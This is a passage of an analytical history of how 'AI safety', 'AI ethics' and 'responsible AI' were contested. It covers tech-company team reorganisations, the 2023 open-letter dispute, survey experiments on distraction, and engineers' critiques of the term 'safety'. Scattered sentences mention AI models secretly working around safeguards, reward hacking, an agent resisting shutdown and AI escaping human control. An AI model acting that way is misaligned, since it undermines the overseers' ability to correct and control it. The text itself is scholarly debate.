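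The remaining researchers kept their subject but had a new manager, and their team now sat under the label "responsible AI". Dean was already using the label in December, so Google did not invent it to escape the scandal. But the label let Google present the reorganised work as a company responsibility while its "ethical AI" researchers were publicly criticising their employer.

### Microsoft and Meta move the work into product groups

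Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's principles. It created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company.

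In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, but he refused. He said the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving to product groups. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft closed what remained of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

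Microsoft said it had spent six years increasing the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who put its principles into practice. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, reported this alongside objections from former staff. One told Platformer that product teams often did not know how to apply the Office's principles, and that the ethics and society team had helped them do so. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft kept the office that wrote the rules but closed the team that helped designers interpret them.

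That group's influence had already been limited. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate an artist's style from little more than the artist's name. The group proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking them. The company says it made other changes in response to the warning.

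Meta closed two teams. The first, Responsible Innovation, had about two dozen engineers and ethics experts, and had looked for potential harms in Meta's products since 2018. Meta disbanded it in September 2022, after reporting its first fall in revenue since going public. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that the company said it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of the staff, but did not guarantee everyone a job.

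The second was the Responsible AI team, which Meta had formed in 2019. Its work included checking whether the company trained its models on diverse enough information, according to Startup Daily. In November 2023 Meta moved most of the team to the group building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Verdict describes this as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. A spokesman said in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that the staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

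A reasonable argument for these moves is that an ethicist inside a product team can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change, whereas a central team may hear of it too late. But this ethicist may now report to a manager whose main task is to release the product. Part of the job is saying "no" or "slow down", as Platformer observes, and that is harder to say to one's own manager. The companies' statements do not show which effect was stronger, because they describe where people went and not which products changed.

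### How "safety" took in moderation, bias and brand protection

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. In January 2024, Google split up the team of about 30, shortly after its leader left the role. According to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, 90 percent of the members moved to trust and safety and the rest stayed where they were, apparently with no layoffs. Some employees doubted whether Google could still live up to its promise of responsible development, according to an extract of the same report at OODA Loop. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

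"Trust and safety" is the usual name at internet companies for the department that deals with fraud, harassment and other abuse of a service. This sense of "safety" is unrelated to superintelligence or to the robots in "Concrete Problems". In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people building the models. It also confirmed that it had moved other responsibility teams into its trust and safety department, which was doing more testing of AI. Google gave clearer accountability as its reason for both moves and described them under the heading "Responsibility and safety".

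Chatbots and image generators gave companies a practical reason to combine work on ethics, safety and brand protection. These products generate text and images, so a company can use similar filters and tests to catch racist abuse, instructions for a weapon or a picture that embarrasses the company. Brand protection already overlapped with ethics at Microsoft, where a memo about Bing Image Creator warned of "negative PR" as well as harm to artists.

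In a March 2024 Semafor article, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the term now covered human extinction, algorithmic bias and the diversity of people in generated images. He gave Google's transfer of its Responsible Innovation staff as an example. Google's Gemini model had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and some people in the industry feared that such disputes would make all AI safety a partisan issue.

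Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair were different projects and needed different names. He guessed that people who worked on bias were widening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, also thought the confusion was deliberate, but blamed people concerned with diversity who were good at working within bureaucracies. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted people to name the problem they meant, such as deepfakes.

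Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed that the broad meaning was new. She said academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that others were now trying to narrow it. Two older uses of the word had met inside the same companies. Nelson was right about trust and safety departments, and Albergotti was right that a small group worried about catastrophe had used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the previous decade.

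The reorganisations offer little support for Yudkowsky's explanation. Google's managers moved its reviewers to trust and safety, and had ordinary reasons to combine teams that checked the same products. In Langley and colleagues' terms, this was configurational boundary-work, imposed from above. Yudkowsky's separate point about priorities is stronger. Albergotti compared a single team for all AI harms to a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions. A large company can employ specialists in each subject, but they still compete for the same budget and the same executives' attention.

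In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) found a similarly wide range of risks in 75 documents collected from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by July 2025. The risks ran from toxic language and bias to biological weapons and models that secretly work around their safeguards. The companies presented responsibility for safety as shared with users and governments, and rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm. However, De and colleagues defined safety broadly and included documents about trust or responsibility that never used the word, so their study is better evidence of the range of harms these companies discuss than of what the companies mean by "safety".

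### The names in 2026

Microsoft still uses "responsible AI" in a job title and in the names of an office and an annual report. Natasha Crampton is Chief Responsible AI Officer, and the Office of Responsible AI still reviews sensitive uses. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. When Montgomery cut the ethics and society team, he cited a demand for speed from two executives, one of whom was Scott.

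The label now covers much more than it did in 2022, when Microsoft's Standard gave fairness its own heading and put safety under "reliability and safety". Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, with separate requirements for AI agents, for chatbots that people may become emotionally attached to and for its most capable models. The requirements for those models address loss of control, one of the oldest concerns of people who worried about superintelligence. Microsoft's "responsible AI" thus now includes catastrophic risks, while other companies have expanded "safety" to cover bias and moderation.

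Microsoft's programme partly fits what Gieryn calls the protection of autonomy. The company wrote its own rules when few AI laws existed, and can point to those rules when legislators propose new laws. But its staff also analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the Standard, which by then was partly a way of complying with outside regulation.

In the documents that De and colleagues collected, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Team. Anthropic uses "responsible" to refer to the precautions a company should take as its models become more capable, and the team is part of its policy on catastrophic risks. The teams that Google and Meta broke up also had "responsible" in their names, but the Anthropic team's work is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted "safety" to mean.

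## The 2023 dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

In the spring of 2023, AI safety and AI ethics researchers began attacking each other's priorities in open letters and the press, but rarely in research papers. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, and public interest in the danger of human extinction rose quickly afterwards. Safety researchers took the opportunity to ask governments to act. Several well-known ethics researchers objected that this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

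### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They worried both about propaganda and lost jobs and about "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. They also proposed new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm and public funding for technical AI safety research.

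This letter placed the heads of AI companies outside the boundary by stating that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This was expansion in Gieryn's sense, because the signatories claimed that governments and outside experts should have authority that companies held.

The institute cited twelve works in support of its opening sentence. The list was alphabetical, so "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper Google had told Gebru to retract, appeared directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The "parrots" in the title are language models, which produce likely sequences of words without understanding them.

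Four of the paper's authors, Gebru, Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms of "so-called AI" "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes more of the reply. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and they called the letter's digital minds "imagined".

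PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports the critics' own list of dangers: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The critics also refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". Their reply served two of Gieryn's goals, monopolization by calling the other side's subject imaginary, and protection of autonomy by objecting to the use of their research for an agenda they rejected.

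Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation meant only that the cited researchers endorsed that one sentence. This defence fails because the sentence was about AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", a phrase the four objected to. The institute had a stronger case when it denied ignoring present harms. In its published FAQ, it listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, and thanked the scholars who had exposed them.

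Both groups wanted regulation, and neither trusted company executives to decide for everyone, but they were now quarrelling in public. Other critics went further and questioned whether the subject was science. The newsletter AI Snake Oil titled its response *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. In May, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, told readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". This comes closer to Gieryn's own examples than anything else written in the dispute, because it places a rival's claims outside science, as the Edinburgh anatomists did with phrenology.

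### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for experts to sign. It called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The introduction said that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that a public list of signatories would show them how many others agreed.

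The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and DeepMind's three founders all signed the one-sentence statement, which was almost entirely about the risk of extinction. All six had served on the Puerto Rico scientific committee in 2015, when the organisers kept the words "risk" and "extinction" out of their letter.

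The statement's wording excludes nobody, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) referred to "Top AI Scientists", and the website divided the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". This was expansion again, and it used scientific standing to argue that AI belonged among the problems that governments already treated as emergencies. The centre called addressing present harms "crucial" in the press release but did not mention them in the widely quoted statement.

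Some people who worked on ethics or responsibility also signed, including Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of its responsible AI researchers in 2021, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study that applies Gieryn's term "boundary-work" to these communities.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair challenge to an executive who signs such a statement and keeps building AI, but it has less force against an academic who expects the danger in ten or twenty years and wants governments to prepare.

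### *Nature*'s editorial and its critics

In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its conclusion, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". The editors also compared the extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors, who help decide what counts as science, thus engaged in monopolization by placing the people giving the warnings, some of them eminent computer scientists, outside serious discussion.

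According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion of risk and regulation and shut out other perspectives. They warned that doomsday talk encouraged nations to race one another.

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of CSER, first responded in *Nature and the Machines*, written with Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director. Price and Connelly (2023) called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their main complaint was about risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers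 put the risk nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. To set the worry aside, *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be extremely confident that it was wrong, and Price doubts that they had the expertise for that.

The obvious objection is that this reasoning would let anybody block any project by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. His argument succeeds against dismissing the risk, but it relies on experts' rough guesses and doesn't show how to divide a budget between preventing extinction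 and preventing wrongful arrests. Price concedes that major figures stand on both sides, and he answers one claim to authority with another when he stresses the standing of scientists like Russell.

### Whether extinction talk helps AI companies

*Nature*'s editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating what they do now. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar complaint in *Scientific American*, contrasting "end-of-days hype" around AI firms with deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care.

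Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies turn public debate towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by downplaying risks. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

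The researchers conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported". This is a reasonable judgment of the published arguments, but a few examples can't show that the effects are absent. One of the researchers also works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

Companies had reasons to take either side. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and in November 2023 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. That argument is useful to firms that want to avoid rules for their most capable models. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter, had co-founded OpenAI and later left, and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Tegmark said that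 Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The fact that someone profits from a warning is a reason to check it carefully, but doesn't settle whether it is true.

### The argument from eugenics

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the fullest attack on the ideas behind the safety movement. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists place great moral weight on people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on values from Anglo-American eugenics, and that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of eugenics persist in the AGI movement. As a result, they write, the movement's systems harm marginalised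 people and centralise power, while its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to make safe.

The usual reply is that an idea's origins don't make it false. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which people of every political view still use. Whether an AI agent would resist being switched off depends on how people build and train it, and an engineer can investigate that without knowing who first worried about it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. One reason to doubt that is that it covers both the companies racing to build AGI and people at MIRI who want them to stop.

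The ancestry of an idea may matter more when judging priorities. If someone ranks extinction above discrimination because trillions of people might exist in the future, it is fair to ask where that way of counting came from and whom it neglects. Gebru and Torres are most persuasive here. But people can fear extinction without being longtermists if they think it might happen to people now alive.

As boundary-work, the argument resembles the Edinburgh anatomists' attack on George Combe's religious ambitions, which could not by itself show that phrenology was wrong.

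### Shared causes and shared remedies

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, doctoral students who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argued against treating present and future harms from AI as rival concerns. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* in August 2023, they pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry, and they traced both kinds of harm to the same causes.

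One cause is that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably do what its designers intend. An American health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm measured need by past spending. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. The robot vacuum cleaner example in the Puerto Rico agenda shows the same kind of mistake. Another cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

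Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety, transparency and the study of social effects. Several of these proposals overlap with what Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wanted.

Brauner and Chan admit that the overlap is incomplete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might reduce present harms without helping to prevent a loss of control. Audits can also check for very different things depending on who designs them, so two groups that agree on auditing can still compete over what the audits should cover.

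Shiri Dori-Hacohen did not fit either side. The pause letter cited a paper she had co-written on how existing AI might worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war. She agreed with parts of the letter but disliked its use of her work because, she said, AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to add to those dangers.

### Testing whether concern about extinction diverts attention

The diversion argument is a causal claim that most people on both sides asserted or denied without evidence. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini gave a fairly precise version in October 2023, saying that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested that diversion happens because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct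 it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this distraction occurs among members of the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans.

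The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

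The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The P value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
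| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven numbers for immediate harm is negative, though they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. That one result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

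This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but weak evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. Someone rating harms one at a time can give all of them a high score, whereas a foundation or a parliamentary committee has to choose among them. Buolamwini's claim was about money and legislators' time, and Hoes and Gilardi measured neither. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it takes their result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

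Evidence about money is much thinner. In *Attention on existential risk from AI*, Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety side, looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers and grants up to late 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

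These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics. They don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction, and Grunewald notes that grants can take many months to follow a change in mood. His search data are harder to interpret. By his estimate, interest in extinction slightly raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and lowered interest in copyright. The estimated effect on interest in "AI ethics" was also just below zero. He calls each kind of evidence weak by itself. The fact that most favours the critics is that three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 covered subjects related to extinction.

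Three years later, the diversion claim looked wrong about public opinion, but nobody had shown whether it was right about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

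### What the two sides called each other

The "Stochastic Parrots" authors described the Future of Life Institute as "longtermist". Longtermists had chosen that word for themselves, but in this dispute it suggested people who cared more about hypothetical future people than about people alive now. It fitted some of the pause letter's supporters but not others, such as Brauner and Chan, who were worried about AI systems that people might build "within this decade or the next ones".

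Ethics researchers were not the main users of the word "doomer". In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to readers, an opponent of the pause complained that "AI doomers" had presented their case better than "AI optimists". The optimists here were people who wanted AI research to continue at full speed, and many ethics researchers would have belonged to neither side. Even Hoes, announcing results that safety researchers welcomed, called their concern "sci-fi doom".

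Safety researchers, for their part, often called the other side's subject "near-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, a paper they first posted in December 2023, explain why this and other common names mislead:

- *Near-term* or *short-term* is inaccurate, because discrimination and inequality will not end soon. It can also make people who give them priority sound short-sighted.
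- *Long-term* flatters those who use it of themselves, and the harms may arrive within a decade.
- *Ethics* is misleading as a name for one side only, because longtermism and effective altruism are themselves positions in moral philosophy.
- *Safety*, if it means only preventing extinction, implies that a biased policing system is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Some critics of the narrow meaning tried to claim the word for their own work instead of rejecting it.
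- *Alignment* can be a euphemism. Someone whom a biased program has refused a job might not call the problem "misalignment".

Their point about "long-term" soon gained support from the 2026 hacking incident that METR investigated, which many people in 2023 would have considered a distant risk.

Bristow and colleagues think the dispute stems partly from a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, not just from vocabulary, and that disputes over urgency, money and good faith follow from it. That factual disagreement would exist without any boundary-work, but it doesn't explain why people who supported some of the same regulations refused to be associated with one another. The labels probably contributed to that refusal. Bristow and colleagues warn that once people sort themselves into two camps, each camp loses the members who could have helped it understand the other's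 views.

Some people still crossed the divide between the two camps. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson shared it on Twitter and added that her working group thought both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

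## Rival claims to the word "safety"

As "AI safety" became a familiar phrase, people outside the community that had popularised it began to claim the word for their own work. Engineers who prevent accidents in aircraft and nuclear reactors argued that AI researchers were misusing it. Some philosophers and social scientists wanted it to cover more harms, while one critic of the AI industry advised others to reject the word.

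### A hospital model that does what its designers intended

System safety engineering, the older discipline, prevents accidents by analysing hazards across a whole system, including the people who operate it.

A hospital buys an AI model that ranks emergency department patients by urgency, using what a nurse records when they arrive. It does this as well as an experienced doctor, as its designers intended. One night it gives a low rank to a man with mild stomach pain, as a doctor would have done. The pain is an early sign of a serious infection. The nurses used to walk round the waiting room every half hour, but they now trust the ranking and rarely do. Nobody notices that the man is getting worse, and he dies.

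Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, defined the terms needed to analyse such a death in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | What the system must do to satisfy people's intentions or needs | Rank patients by urgency on arrival |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | A patient is getting worse and nobody is checking |
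| Risk | How likely the hazard is, and how severe the harm | Perhaps one low-ranked patient in 500, who may die |
| Safety requirement | A rule, derived from assessing the risk, that makes the harm less likely or less severe | A nurse re-examines every waiting patient each half hour |

A more accurate model would not remove this hazard, because the ranking was reasonable when the man arrived. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines a hazard as a state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst outside conditions, such as an unusually crowded night. Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that this definition leads designers to focus on the states a system should never be in. The hospital can't control how many people fall ill, but it can make sure someone checks on waiting patients.

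### Alignment as a system requirement

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers confuse system requirements with safety. People's intentions and needs depend on their values, so Khlaaf concludes that value alignment is one kind of system requirement. But a system can harm people by meeting its requirements, as the hospital's model did, so evidence that a system does what its designers intended doesn't show that it is safe.

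Khlaaf argues that even if the designers added "do not harm patients" to the model's requirements, they would still need a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harms that nobody foresaw when writing the specification.

This argument is convincing against anyone who uses alignment as a measure of safety, but neither Christiano nor the InstructGPT paper equated the two. Khlaaf also counts a system's failure to meet its requirements as a possible source of harm. An AI that pursued goals its designers never intended would be such a failure, so people who worry about superintelligence could accept Khlaaf's definitions and call misalignment the hazard they study.

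Two years later Khlaaf, by then at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, accused AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that these groups have borrowed engineers' terms and dropped the standards behind them. A *safety case*, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers use one to show that a system meets an existing target, whereas Google DeepMind described using one to set a target. In engineering, the strictest of four standard levels requires a safety function to fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have instead proposed to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining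 catastrophe.

Khlaaf and Myers West think this matters most in the armed forces, where officials may take a familiar term as a sign that a system meets military standards. They also ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. But he thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and representatives of the public should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of doing both. They also accuse supporters of "AI safety" of helping the military adopt AI faster. That accusation is too sweeping, since MIRI has called for a halt to AI development.

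The dispute extends to *red-teaming*. In computer security this means staging an attack to test how well an organisation detects it and responds, but AI developers use the word for trying to make a model produce harmful outputs. Khlaaf considers this a misuse of the term. The Edinburgh Futures Institute counts the same practice among the achievements of responsible AI research, in a blog post arguing that "Safe AI is Responsible AI".

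### Accidents that a better model would not explain

In a 2020 workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe tested the vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" against real failures. They looked for cases that fitted its descriptions of three of the five problems.

They chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida because its software did not distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after failing to identify her as a pedestrian. News reports focused on these technical errors. But both companies were in effect testing their cars on public roads and should have expected errors, so American accident investigators also asked why nobody had prevented the deaths. Tesla's driver could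 have taken over, but the car's design had let him rely on it too much. Uber's managers rarely checked the recordings of its test drivers' behaviour, and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Watson learned from medical guidelines and journals because privacy law kept it from using patients' records. Regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but so few cases could not change Watson's recommendations. By the time the project closed, no doctor had trusted Watson enough to use it on patients.

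"Concrete Problems" defined accidents by comparing what a system does with what its designer wanted. Raji and Dobbe object that this assumes a well-meaning designer. Netflix, for instance, was sued for exposing subscribers' viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. Any harm to privacy there came from pursuing the company's goal. Raji and Dobbe want the people a system affects to help decide what it must not do.

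Because the cases were chosen to fit the three problems, they can't show how often accidents have organisational causes. Nor do they make technical research less useful, since better software might have saved both people who died in the crashes. But they do show that technical research leaves out causes that investigators considered decisive.

Dobbe generalises the point with one of Leveson's lessons, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Airlines fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they update the forecasts with measurements and train pilots for sudden changes. A face-recognition system that makes no mistakes can still be dangerous if a government uses it to persecute people.

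In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, published in February 2025, Dobbe applied this lesson to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had written for governments. The report's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that a model cannot be safe by itself, because safety depends on everything around it. He calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests building simpler models for many critical uses. This advice is useful to a hospital choosing its software, but less useful to a government worried about a model that millions of people already use for purposes nobody can list.

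These engineers would gain authority if others adopted their definition, as Gieryn would expect of boundary-work, but their examples are good evidence whatever their motives. The boundary also proved easy to cross, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names Dobbe among its informal reviewers. The arguments do not depend on the label "safety" either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Leveson repeatedly and offers lessons from past disasters to "responsible AI".

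### Whether critics should claim the word or refuse it

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House official Alondra Nelson tried to change what "AI safety" meant before governments had committed much money to it. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, they observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models and was planning a safety summit.

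Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and said that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers. In a passage that Albergotti later quoted, they wrote that advanced digital technologies, if left unchecked, serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. Making AI safe would therefore include protecting those values. This claim is broader than the engineers' and is a clear case of what Gieryn calls expansion.

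Some cooperation followed. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a Stanford workshop that Lazar helped organise for safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued there that the mathematics of reward hacking is also a reason to involve more people in designing AI, presumably because a few designers are likely to miss something others care about. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a model trained on rules written by members of the public, which did modestly better on tests for bias than one trained on researchers' rules. In both talks, a method or argument from technical safety research supported a concern of ethics researchers.

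Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a boundary object and compares two of its meanings. A California bill focused on mass casualties and enormous financial losses, while the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination, so a model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. Wang thinks recognising this difference keeps the meaning of safety open to public debate. But a shared word can also hide a disagreement. Wang's example is American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which officials can present as a safety measure even though an arms race might make a catastrophe more likely.

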